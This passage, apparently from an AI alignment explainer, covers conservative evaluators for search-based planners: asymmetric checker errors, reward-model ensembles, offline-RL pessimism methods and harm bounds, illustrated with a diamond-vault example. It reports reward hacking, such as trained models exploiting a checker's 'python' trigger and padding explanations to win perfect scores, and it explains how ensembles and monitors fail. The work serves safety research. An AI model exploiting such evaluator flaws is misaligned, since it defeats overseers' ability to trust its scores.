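This is evidence that a stronger optimiser need not exploit a predictor's errors more, but it comes from only two tasks with two-dimensional actions and one trained model per setting. The sampling planners ran only six rounds at each step, whereas the plans on Wall began to get worse after 11 rounds. Younger also did not carry out the plans from earlier rounds, so the experiment could not detect a search that found a good plan and then replaced it with a worse one.

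## A conservative reporter

A reporter can err by approving a harmful plan (a false approval) or rejecting a good one (a false rejection). Under search, false approvals are much more harmful. The planner carries out only plans that the reporter approves, so one false approval among thousands of candidates can decide what the system does. A false rejection removes one option, and the planner usually has others that are nearly as good.

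A conservative reporter therefore makes many false rejections to avoid false approvals. This protects against plans like the photograph plan, but not against wrong forecasts like the one behind the gate plan.

Suppose a language model keeps answering a question until a checker passes one of its answers, and 10% of its answers are right. If the checker rejects nine in ten right answers but never passes a wrong one, the model needs about 100 tries instead of 10, but the answer that passes is right. A checker that passes every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones is much faster, but out of 1,000 answers it passes 100 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so about 15% of the answers it passes are wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that false approvals limit the accuracy of this method, however much computing power is used.

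Training shows the same asymmetry, though not always. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of checkers that make mistakes while training language models. A common measure of such a checker, used in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), is

**J = 1 − false approval rate − false rejection rate**

A perfect checker has J = 1, and a random one has J = 0. In one coding experiment, a model trained with a perfect checker scored 20.8. With a checker at J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false approvals.

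That gap is small because the errors were random, so the model could not learn to cause them. False approvals do more damage than false rejections mainly when a search can find them. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly approved answers containing the word "python". The trained model then got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. If errors are purely random, false rejections can even do more damage than false approvals, as they did in a study of maths word problems cited by Arunkumar and colleagues.

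### A thousand plans and two thresholds

The obvious way to make a reporter stricter is to raise the score a plan needs for approval. Suppose the vault's planner has 900 sound plans, each really worth 60 points, and 100 harmful plans, each really worth 0. The reporter's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points on sound plans and 30 on harmful ones, which tend to be stranger.

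| | Threshold of 40 | Threshold of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans approved | 880 | 450 |
| Sound plans lost | 20 | 450 |
| Harmful plans approved, on average | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| Harmful share of approved plans | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the top-scoring plan is harmful | 11% | 11% |

The higher threshold is worthwhile for a planner that picks an approved plan at random. It halves the risk, and although it rules out 430 more sound plans, 450 remain.

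The stricter threshold does not help a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan. The highest score is usually above 90, so the planner picks the same plan under either threshold, and that plan is harmful 11% of the time. This is about twenty times the risk of picking at random from the plans that pass the stricter threshold. Raising the threshold to 90 would not help either. On average, only 1.2 sound plans and 0.13 harmful ones would pass, so about 10% of the approved plans would be harmful.

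The reporter can protect a planner that picks the top-scoring plan only by changing the ranking. Suppose it subtracts the typical size of its error on each plan from that plan's score, which takes 10 points from each sound plan and 30 from each harmful one. The chance that a harmful plan wins then falls from 11% to about 1%. As with shrinkage, this only requires information about which scores are unreliable.

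### Abstaining, and staying close to known cases

A threshold protects the planner when no plan reaches it, because the reporter can then abstain and the system can do nothing or ask a person. If a false approval is a hundred times as bad as a false rejection, the reporter should approve a plan only when the probability p that the plan is good satisfies 100(1 − p) < p, which means p must exceed about 99%. But abstaining can also be unsafe, as when a vault does nothing while a thief takes the diamond.

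Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed deciding which cases to approve by using a conservative concept, a simple rule that approves as few cases as possible. *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with numbers. A learner is told that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. The simplest rule that fits is "odd numbers", which also admits 9⁹⁹⁹. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and admits far fewer numbers. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" admits the fewest, but it is not simple and would never approve anything new. A planner searching for the largest number in the category would head towards enormous numbers under the first rule but stop at 19 under the second.

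The entry's main example is an AI that has to make a burrito. A learner that has seen a burrito poisoned with botulinum may learn to avoid botulinum but still accept ricin, and nobody can list every poison in advance. Yudkowsky hopes that a narrow rule built from a few good burritos would exclude poisons that nobody thought of.

The rule has to cover what causes the images, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. In the vault example, a reporter that was conservative about videos would still approve the photograph plan. It might reject the plan if it were instead conservative about what is in the room, but it would then have to infer the room's contents correctly from the predictor's internal state.

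Yudkowsky applies the same idea to plans. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them instead of using nanotechnology. If an unusual step looked much better than the alternatives, the planner would flag it for a person to check. He also warns that a strong search might find a dangerous case inside the conservative boundary.

Commenters tried to connect the idea to existing methods. One suggested training an ordinary classifier that penalises false approvals a hundred times more than false rejections, and also penalises complexity. Yudkowsky had replied to a similar suggestion that ambiguity is the harder problem, because the examples may not be enough to show what the person meant. Another reader on Arbital proposed making the thing most likely to be a burrito rather than the most burrito-like thing, which would require good probabilities for what "burrito"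 means.

The entry gives no algorithm, but *From Curiosity to Caution* tests something similar on language models. It trains a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network does worse on unusual answers, and its error α serves as a measure of novelty. The planner then ranks answers by

**cautious score = score − λα**

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With 512 candidate answers to maths word problems, the plain reward model's choice was right 71.5% of the time, and the cautious score's choice 81.1%. On a set of harder reasoning tasks that the small network had never seen, the plain reward model fell to 1.7% and the cautious score reached 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and picking the least novel answer did better than both, at 22.1%. On those tasks the reward model's scores did more harm than good, and the penalty removed only part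 of it.

### Asking several reporters

A second way to find unreliable scores is to train several reporters and see where they disagree. Researchers call such a group an ensemble. If its members give a plan the scores r₁ to rₖ, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the planner can use one of these as the plan's score:

- **the mean:** μ
- **the mean minus a multiple of the spread:** μ − cσ, or μ − λσ² if the penalty uses the variance
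- **the minimum:** the lowest of r₁ to rₖ

The last two are conservative. A bad plan scores well on the mean if one member overrates it by enough, but it scores well on the minimum only if every member overrates it.

Early results were encouraging. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles of five reward models, deliberately mislabelling a quarter of the training comparisons. Selecting candidates by the ensemble's mean score still eventually lowered the true score, but they saw no decline with up to 12,500 candidates when they used the minimum score or the variance penalty.

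Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference labels and reached a more cautious conclusion. Ensembles reduced the exploitation but did not end it, because the members made similar mistakes. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, yet every member gave these summaries high scores. Ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed only in preference training. Taking the minimum of the members' scores did worse than the other rules for combining them.

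More recent work explains how the rules are related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary that can shift belief towards the lower scores but pays a price for each shift, set by β. The resulting score is

**cautious score = −β log(average of e^(−r/β) over the members)**

A very large β penalises the adversary so heavily that the formula gives the mean, while a β near zero gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β), the mean minus a variance penalty.

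Suppose eight members of a ten-member ensemble score a plan 1 and two score it 0. The mean is 0.8 and the minimum is 0. The formula gives 0.59 for β = 0.5 and 0.16 for β = 0.1. The variance penalty gives a similar score, 0.64, for β = 0.5, but for β = 0.05 it gives −0.8, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues also point out that with five members the estimated variance is typically off by about 70%, and that a penalty helps only if the spread tracks the real uncertainty.

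### Members that share their mistakes

The spread often fails to track the uncertainty, because members trained on the same data learn the same errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences. Let each of J members have errors with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two members. Then

- **variance of the mean's error = σ²[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]**
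- **average disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J**

Here disagreement is the variance of the members' scores around their mean. For five members and σ² = 1:

| Correlation of errors | Variance of the mean's error | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

As the members' errors become more alike, the ensemble becomes less accurate and its members agree more. A penalty on disagreement therefore shrinks when it is most needed. Adding members helps little. At a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above two.

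The scores alone cannot reveal an error that every member of the ensemble shares. Suppose every member overrates a plan by 10 points. They would give the same scores if the plan were 10 points better and they were all correct, so only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for training. As an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the trained model approaches the one that best satisfies the bias.

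Using models from different developers is not enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the plain mean of verdicts from four different language models. Accuracy on maths problems rose at first and then fell, while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The conservative rules did not clearly beat the mean in a test by Afrin and Shihab. With five judges and 32 candidate answers per problem, the mean picked a right answer for 10.0% of problems, and the minimum and the uncertainty penalty each did so for 10.8%, a difference well within chance. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could not detect small benefits.

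The penalty worked in some of Bakshi and Bose's simulated robot experiments and failed in others. Their cautious ensemble subtracted one standard deviation from the mean of five scorers' scores. The table gives the true return under hard search, with the number of successful runs.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Single scorer | Cautious ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, synthetic labels | 898 (10 of 10) | 504 (11 of 20) | 801 (10 of 10) |
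| Drawer, human labels | 898 (10 of 10) | 216 (0 of 20) | 261 (1 of 10) |
| Plate, synthetic labels | 1,111 (10 of 10) | 436 (15 of 20) | 406 (8 of 10) |

Bakshi and Bose think that with synthetic labels, the scorers gave different scores to the unfamiliar corner that attracted the arm on the drawer task, so the penalty steered the planner away from it. With human labels, they think all five scorers had learned from the same 300 comparisons and shared the errors that the planner was exploiting, so the penalty had no effect on them.

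Across the settings tested, the ensemble's disagreement understated the real spread of the errors by a factor of up to 2.8. In the example with a thousand plans, subtracting an error estimate 2.8 times too small would leave a 5% chance that a harmful plan wins, instead of 1%.

### Optimistic and pessimistic verifiers

Designers can also ask which way a reporter errs on average. Arunkumar and colleagues tested this in their task with an exactly computable reward. A language model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, citing features such as the user's role. A program lists every smallest set of features that settles the decision, and the true reward is high when the explanation cites those features and few others.

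The researchers then degraded this exact check in seven ways and trained the model for 150 steps against each version. Before training, they measured whether each version was optimistic (scoring explanations above their true reward on average) or pessimistic (scoring them below it). The untrained model's true reward was 0.731. Two figures in a cell come from two training runs.

| Verifier | Average error before training | Its own score at the end | True reward at the end | Steps with no signal |
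|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0 | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features settle the decision? | +0.185 | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Outcome only: is the stated decision right? | +0.163 | 1.000 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Recall only: are the relevant features included? | +0.052 | 1.000 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Coarse: treats similar features as one | +0.020 | 0.961, 0.975 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
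| Random noise, 5% | −0.027 | 0.814 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Random noise, 15% | −0.060 | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Random noise, 30% | −0.117 | 0.456 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Language model as judge | −0.067 | 1.000 | 0.865 | 26 |
| Outdated policy, one rule missing | −0.083 | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |

The sufficiency and recall checks cannot penalise irrelevant features, so the model learned to add more of them. The number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one sufficiency run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, but fell below 4 under the exact check. One late explanation cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and received a perfect score.

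The outcome-only check failed differently. Training compared eight explanations at a time and reinforced the better ones, but nearly all the explanations stated the right decision. In 137 of 150 steps, all eight got the same score, so the model had nothing to learn from.

Arunkumar and colleagues advise designers to lean towards pessimistic verifiers when they have to choose. For the same amount of misranking that reached the training, optimistic verifiers reduced true reward by 2.3 times as much as pessimistic ones did. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The damage from the sufficiency check was also much smaller in that implementation (0.017 to 0.096, against about 0.218).

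Pessimism alone did not make a verifier safe. With 30% noise the model ended at 0.641, about as low as under the sufficiency check, because a verifier that ranks explanations badly rewards the wrong ones even if its scores are too low. The coarse check was slightly optimistic but did little harm, since it ranked explanations almost correctly. The language-model judge counted as pessimistic in the test before training, yet its scores during training were higher than the true reward. A reporter can therefore still give scores that are too high on examples a search produces, even if its scores were too low on the examples its designers tested.

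## A conservative predictor, and the choice between the two

A conservative reporter cannot stop the gate plan because the forecast it receives is already wrong, so the caution has to be built into the predictor. A conservative predictor predicts a bad outcome, or applies a penalty, wherever it has little evidence about what an action will do.

Most methods for building a conservative predictor come from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from a fixed record of past actions and their results. The system cannot try actions while it learns, so it gets no new experience that could correct a false forecast.

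### Penalising uncertain forecasts

The simplest method leaves the forecast alone and lowers the score. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r for each forecast step with

**cautious reward = r − λu**

Here u is an upper limit on the predictor's error for that situation and action, and λ converts the error into lost reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and u limits the gap between the predicted and real probabilities of any event, then λ = γ/(1 − γ) is large enough, where γ is the discount factor.

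With this penalty, a policy's forecast total is never higher than its true value. The proof has three steps.

1. A wrong forecast at one step leads to the wrong next situation. The cost of the error is the difference between what the forecast situation and the real one are truly worth.
2. These differences, discounted and added up over the whole forecast, equal the gap between the forecast total and the true value.
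3. The penalty at each step is at least as large as that step's difference, so subtracting it removes any overestimate.

In the earlier example, a sound clamp is worth 11 points and a faulty one 10, but the learned model swaps these values. The model's error is 0.01 and λ is 10, so the penalty is 0.1 for each step on which the clamp holds. This lowers the faulty clamp's forecast from 11 to 9.9 and the sound clamp's from 10 to 9. Neither forecast now exceeds the clamp's true value, but the planner still picks the faulty clamp because the total penalties are nearly equal.

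The proof also assumes a correct limit on the error. In practice, Yu and colleagues train several networks that each forecast a range of next situations, and use the widest range as u. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee. The estimate also counts randomness in the world as uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula but describes u as the disagreement among the networks, which measures only what they have failed to learn.

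The penalty improved the result on eleven of twelve standard datasets for simulated walking robots. The exception was a dataset from a hopping robot that included expert behaviour. On that dataset, the planner scored 56 without the penalty and 24 with it, on a scale where 100 is expert level, while plain imitation of the data scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the data contains it. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the penalty for use on physical robots.

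*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard boundary instead. A detector marks a pair of situation and action as "known" if it can guarantee that the model's error there is small, and as "unknown" otherwise. Any forecast that reaches an unknown pair moves to a stopping state called HALT, where every further step is scored −κ. In the vault, dropping a gate on a thief with a cutting torch would be an unknown pair, so the forecast would stop there with a low score.

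The detector also marks as unknown some places where the model is accurate but its accuracy can't be guaranteed. The resulting loss in value depends on how soon the best policy enters unknown territory. With plenty of data and a perfect planner, the loss is at most the full range of possible values multiplied by the average of γᵀ, where T is the number of steps before that happens. For γ = 0.9, this limit is 35% of the range if the best policy enters unknown territory after 10 steps, and 0.5% if it enters after 50.

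*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more recent method that also ends the forecast at unfamiliar transitions, but gives a reward of zero from then on. This discourages a planner from using those transitions only if continuing would have earned more than zero. In a task where every step has a negative reward, a planner might choose unfamiliar transitions to end the forecast early.

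### Assuming the worst plausible world

Other methods change what the predictor forecasts. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, alternate between two kinds of training. One improves the policy inside the learned model. The other adjusts the model to reduce

**λ × (value of the policy in the model) − (log-likelihood of the recorded transitions)**

The second term keeps the model's forecasts close to the record. It dominates where the record has many examples, so the forecasts there stay accurate. Where the record has none, only the first term applies, and the model learns to forecast whatever would be worst for the current policy. For the gate plan, it would forecast that the thief cuts his way out.

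This method scored a total of 826 on twelve robot datasets, compared with 694 without the adversarial step. Expert behaviour would score about 1,200. On some of the datasets, the unaltered model gave the best result.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keep many world models at once. Their agent works as follows.

1. It gives each world model a probability based on everything observed so far.
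2. It collects the most probable models until together they hold more than a fraction β of the total probability.
3. It values each policy by the lowest reward that any of these models forecasts for it.
4. It follows the policy whose lowest forecast is highest.

The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program. It does so more often when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than the agent would, and always when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

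Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Suppose the event is the release of a gas in the vault. One possible world model is a "trap" model that matches the real world exactly until someone releases the gas, after which all rewards are zero for ever. No observation can rule this model out before someone releases the gas. If the trap model is in the agent's set, releasing the gas has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

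The probability that the agent never causes the event is at least 1 − (1 − β)/q, where q is the trap model's initial probability. If q is 0.001, then β = 0.9999 gives at least 90%, and β = 0.99999 gives at least 99%. The designers need not describe the event or even think of it. Over time the agent also earns at least as much as the mentor would, and consults the mentor less and less. However, the true world must be among the agent's models, and the computation is intractable except for very simple sets of models.

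### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a similar worst case to veto single actions. They compare it to a committee of wise people who hold different theories, one of which is correct. A majority vote can miss a danger that only the correct member foresees. If the committee instead acts on the highest risk that any member predicts, it never underestimates the true risk.

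Committee members are not all equally credible, so the method leaves out theories with too little support. It ranks the theories by their probability given the evidence. A theory counts as plausible if it holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Then

**true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory**

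The probability that this holds for every decision in the run is at least 1 − α/p, where p is the prior probability of the true theory.

Suppose a guard evaluates the gate plan with three theories.

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Chance of losing the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Gates hold | 0.90 | 1% |
| Old hinges sometimes fail | 0.08 | 5% |
| A torch cuts through gates | 0.02 | 90% |

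The average risk is 3.1%, so a guard that vetoes plans with an average risk above 10% would allow this one. With α = 0.05, the torch theory is too improbable to count, so the bound is 5% and the plan still passes. With α = 0.01, the torch theory counts, so the bound is 90% and the guard vetoes the plan. If p is 0.25, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 80% for α = 0.05 and at least 96% for α = 0.01. No choice of α helps if none of the theories includes torches.

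Bengio and colleagues tested such guards on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The machine explodes if a pull pays more than a certain amount, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. With α near 0, the guard blocked almost every pull, which prevented explosions but earned little. With α near 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guard performed much like one that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment shows that the bound can prevent harm, but not that it balances risk and reward better than averaging does.

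The veto threshold also matters. Even a guard that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its threshold permitted risks of up to 10% per pull. A game lasts up to 25 pulls, and 25 independent risks of 10% give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

### Four designs compared

Suppose the vault's planner has four plans, scored out of 100: the photograph plan, the gate plan, locking the doors, and a new plan to fill the corridor with fire-fighting foam, which really works 95% of the time. A conservative reporter subtracts a margin for possible errors of judgment, and a conservative predictor subtracts one for possible errors in the forecast. The gate plan scores 98 here to avoid a tie. Bold marks the plan that each design selects.

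| Plan | True value | Reporter margin | Predictor margin | No caution | Cautious reporter | Cautious predictor | Both cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the doors | 80 | 5 | 5 | 80 | 75 | 75 | **70** |
| Photograph | 0 | 60 | 5 | **100** | 40 | **95** | 35 |
| Gate | 0 | 5 | 60 | 98 | **93** | 38 | 33 |
| Foam | 95 | 15 | 15 | 95 | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| *Value obtained* | | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
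| *Value forgone* | | | | 95 | 95 | 95 | 15 |

A cautious reporter rules out the photograph plan, but the planner then chooses the gate plan, whose outcome is easy to judge. Making only the predictor cautious rules out the gate plan but still allows the photograph plan, whose consequences are easy to forecast. The diamond stays safe only when both are cautious, but the planner then does not choose the best plan.

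Caution in one part would be enough if the other part were accurate. Without the gate plan, the planner in the design with the cautious reporter would choose the foam and get 95. Without the photograph plan, the planner in the design with the cautious predictor would do the same. The doubly cautious design gets 80 in both cases, so caution about a part that works loses 15 points.

The drawback of double caution is greater if the vault acts only on plans that score at least 75. The doubly cautious design then rejects all four plans, though two of them are good. Each singly cautious design still approves both good plans, but also approves a harmful one.

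Adding the margins assumes that both parts err together. If the errors are independent and each margin is the typical size of its error, the combined margin is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. The foam then scores 73.8 and the doors 72.9, so the planner picks the foam. But the errors may well be related, because a strange plan is hard both to forecast and to judge.

The table also favours caution by giving the two harmful plans large margins. If the predictor's margin for the gate were only 5, which is plausible for a gate that held in every training scene, the gate would score 88 even with caution in both parts and would again rank first. Tian and colleagues' failed novelty scores and the ensembles whose members made the same mistakes suggest that this can happen.

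Making the world model or the reporter more cautious does not always make up for faults in the other. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe a case with two policies, one that always presses button A and one that always presses button B. Only A earns real reward, but the reporter rewards B. Because the reporter's score depends only on which button is pressed, no change to the world model can make the planner prefer A. A very strict reporter, on the other hand, could reject the gate plan only by lowering its score for trapped thieves in general, which would also rule out traps that work.

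### The worst case needs a notion of bad

Forecasting the worst plausible outcome requires a way to rank outcomes, which in these systems comes from the reporter or its equivalent. Rigter and colleagues, for example, train the world model with the "critic", the network that also estimates future reward for the policy. If the reporter is wrong about which outcomes are worse, the predictor's forecasts will be pessimistic in the wrong direction.

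Suppose the reporter for the photograph plan is a human simulator, which judges only what people would believe from the video. The worst outcome by its standard is that the picture slips and the camera shows an empty pedestal. A predictor that assumes this outcome would lead the planner to hang the picture more securely.

MOPO and MOReL avoid this problem because their penalties depend only on how uncertain the forecast is. But they also penalise harmless uncertainty. If the forecast is uncertain about whether a plan will leave the corridor lights on or off, MOPO lowers the plan's score even if the lights make no difference to the diamond, whereas a worst-case forecast would not.

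Cohen and Hutter's agent needs no definition of a catastrophe, but it still relies on the reward signal to rank policies, because each of its world models forecasts rewards as well as observations. Its safety guarantee works by treating every new event as a possible disaster. This would probably stop a first use of the photograph plan, but the guarantee no longer applies once someone else has carried out such a plan.

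Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to include errors of judgment in the same worst case. Suppose one theory defines harm as the loss of the diamond, and another as a recorded loss. While the recording works, both theories fit the evidence equally well, so their relative probabilities don't change. With a small enough α, both stay in the plausible set. The photograph plan is harmless under the second theory but harmful under the first, so the guard vetoes it. This could also avoid counting caution twice, because the guard uses the single worst theory for each plan, and a theory in which everything goes wrong at once may be too improbable to be in the plausible set.

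But the suggestion works only if the set includes a theory with the right meaning of "harm". Ensuring that it does is close to what ARC wanted from the direct translator. The suggestion also fails if the record contains an undetected theft. The evidence would then favour the theory about recorded losses and could push the correct one out of the set.

### What a slanted forecast hides

The direct translator that Christiano and colleagues hope to train can only report what the predictor represents, and an adversarially trained predictor no longer represents its best estimate of what will happen. Suppose the foam plan has a 95% chance of success given the evidence, but the predictor forecasts failure because the record contains no foam. A perfectly faithful translator would then report that the diamond will be stolen.

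The owner would get the same answer for a promising but untried plan as for one that is certain to fail. She could not tell which plans are worth testing, or whether to look for more evidence or a different plan. In an emergency, when every familiar plan is hopeless, she would also need the real odds.

Keeping the caution separate from the forecast avoids this. With MOPO's penalty, the reporter can still read the unaltered forecast, and the planner subtracts the margin afterwards. The harm bound and Cohen and Hutter's agent also preserve the best estimate, since they keep the probability of each theory. But with these two, the reporter has to interpret each theory or world model separately, and a reporter that has learned to interpret one network's internal state might not be able to interpret another's.

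### When the unfamiliar plan is the good one

A conservative predictor penalises novel defences most, and finding them is the main reason to let a search run the vault. Cohen and Hutter's agent would probably not use foam until its mentor had tried it, however well foam worked. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments by Gaskett, who found that assuming the worst possible outcome does more harm than good.

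A less cautious predictor lets the planner depart further from the recorded behaviour. Yu and colleagues gave MOPO two tasks that the recorded behaviour did not solve. In one, the record showed a simulated cheetah running, and the new task was to jump as high as possible while running. In the other, a four-legged "ant" had learned to run straight ahead and now had to run at a 30-degree angle.

| Task | Best run in the record | Same method without the penalty | With the penalty |
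|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah jumping | 1,809 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
| Ant at an angle | 2,312 | 14 | 2,531 |

In both tasks, the cautious planner outperformed both the recorded behaviour and the planner without caution. The penalty seems to have steered the search away from plans whose predicted rewards were falsely high, while still letting it find unfamiliar behaviour that worked. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, whereas MOReL ends the forecast at the first unknown step. Still, a simulated robot that falls can start again, and a running robot's jump is much closer to the recorded behaviour than a new use of actuators would be.

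### Moving the caution from the forecast to the value

A penalty like MOPO's depends on an accurate estimate of the predictor's error. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) argue in *COMBO* that such estimates are unreliable for neural networks and that a planner can do without them. Their method instead makes the estimated value pessimistic. It generates forecasts with the learned model, then trains the value network to lower the values of situations and actions in those forecasts and raise the values of those in the real data. They prove that the resulting estimate is a lower bound on the true value.

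The forecasts don't change, so the caution has moved towards the reporter's side of the evaluator. The penalty still depends on unfamiliarity, so an outcome that is familiar but misjudged gets none.

Rigter and colleagues' comparison on the twelve robot datasets gives the change some support. COMBO scored 770 in total and MOPO 413. But MOReL, which like MOPO relies on estimates of the model's error, scored 773. The results are therefore stronger evidence against MOPO's penalty than against uncertainty estimates in general.

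### Is pessimism the best rule?

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives a theoretical argument for pessimism. It divides the shortfall of a learned policy into several parts. One is "intrinsic uncertainty", which arises because the record may contain little information about the best policy, and no method can remove it. Another is "spurious correlation", a case of the optimiser's curse, which arises when a poorly tested action happened to do well in the record and misleads the learner. A large enough penalty for uncertainty removes the spurious correlation, and the remaining shortfall depends only on how well the record covers the best policy.

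Jin and colleagues prove that, for a class of problems with a linear structure, no method can improve on the conservative method's worst case by more than a factor that depends on the size of the problem and the number of steps.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replied that this kind of optimality does not single out pessimism. They studied the simplest version of the problem, in which a learner picks one of several options after seeing n past results for each. It picks the option with the highest value of

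**average past result + a/√n**

A negative *a* is pessimistic, because it lowers the value of options with few results. Zero is neutral, and a positive *a* is optimistic. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for *a* within a suitable range, all these rules have nearly the best possible worst case. The worst case depends on the least-tested option, since a pessimistic rule does badly if that option is very good and an optimistic rule does badly if it is very bad.

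They also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. Pessimism does well if the record includes many trials of at least one good option, while optimism does well if it includes many trials of the bad options and few of the good ones. The conditions for pessimism are easier to meet. With ten options, of which a random five are well tested, pessimism has the better guarantee in at least 251 of the 252 possible cases. With only two options, pessimism and optimism are equally likely to have the better guarantee.

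Xiao and colleagues do find that pessimism is favoured when the loss is judged against how hard it is to predict the best option's value. If every estimate is within its margin of error, a pessimist loses at most twice the best option's margin. Suppose a well-tested option has an estimated value of 0.60, give or take 0.05, and a barely tested one has 0.70, give or take 0.50. The pessimist subtracts the margins, compares 0.55 with 0.20, and picks the first, losing nothing if that option is really the best. Whenever the best option has a margin of 0.05, the pessimist loses at most 0.1, however many badly tested rivals there are. The neutral and optimistic rules don't have this guarantee.

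For a vault, the choice therefore depends partly on who produced the record. If skilled guards did, it probably includes some good plans that are well tested, so pessimism is a sensible rule. But ARC's training scenes come from a weak AI, whose record might contain no good answer to a sophisticated theft. Xiao and colleagues' measure also treats missing a good option the same as choosing a bad one. It therefore leaves out a reason for pessimism that applies to an owner who fears an irreversible loss more than a missed opportunity.

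### Where the parallel fails

Research on offline reinforcement learning has tested caution about the predictor far more than caution about the reporter. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that MOPO and MOReL both assume a known reward function. In practice, some of these systems do learn to predict rewards, but from records that contain the true rewards. Yu and colleagues suggest predicting an unknown reward too, with its own error bound. That would account for gaps in the record but not for systematic mistakes in it. If people rated videos of photographs as successes, the record would show the photograph plan as a reliable way to earn reward, and pessimism about unfamiliar actions would leave its score high.

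The benchmarks also report average scores over many attempts, and a bad attempt ends with a reset. A method could have an excellent average and still occasionally fail disastrously.

Designers of these methods can usually choose how cautious to be by testing the result in the simulator. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings on each dataset and reported the best. When they chose the setting without test runs, the total score on the twelve robot datasets fell from 826 to 786. On a set of maze tasks, where the model-based methods were already weak, it fell from 67 to 38. The owner of a vault would also have to choose without test runs, because the level of caution must be set before the first robbery.

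## Limiting the search and testing the evaluator where the planner goes

Designers can also leave the evaluator unchanged and limit how far the planner follows its scores. Some of these limits apply to any evaluator, while others depend on how accurately the evaluator ranks the plans the planner proposes.

### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantiliser ranks its proposals by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best-scoring 1%. Jessica Taylor proposed the method in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. For the vault, the proposals might be the plans that skilled guards would choose, each weighted by how likely a guard would be to choose it.

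The method limits harm because it cannot favour any single plan very much.

1. The top fraction holds a share q of the total probability. Picking within it makes each of those plans 1/q times as likely as before, and rules out all the others.
2. A plan with proposal probability D therefore has a selection probability of at most D/q.
3. Suppose each plan causes some harm c, which is never negative. The quantiliser's expected harm is the sum of selection probability × c, which is at most the sum of D × c, divided by q.

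So

**expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the proposals**

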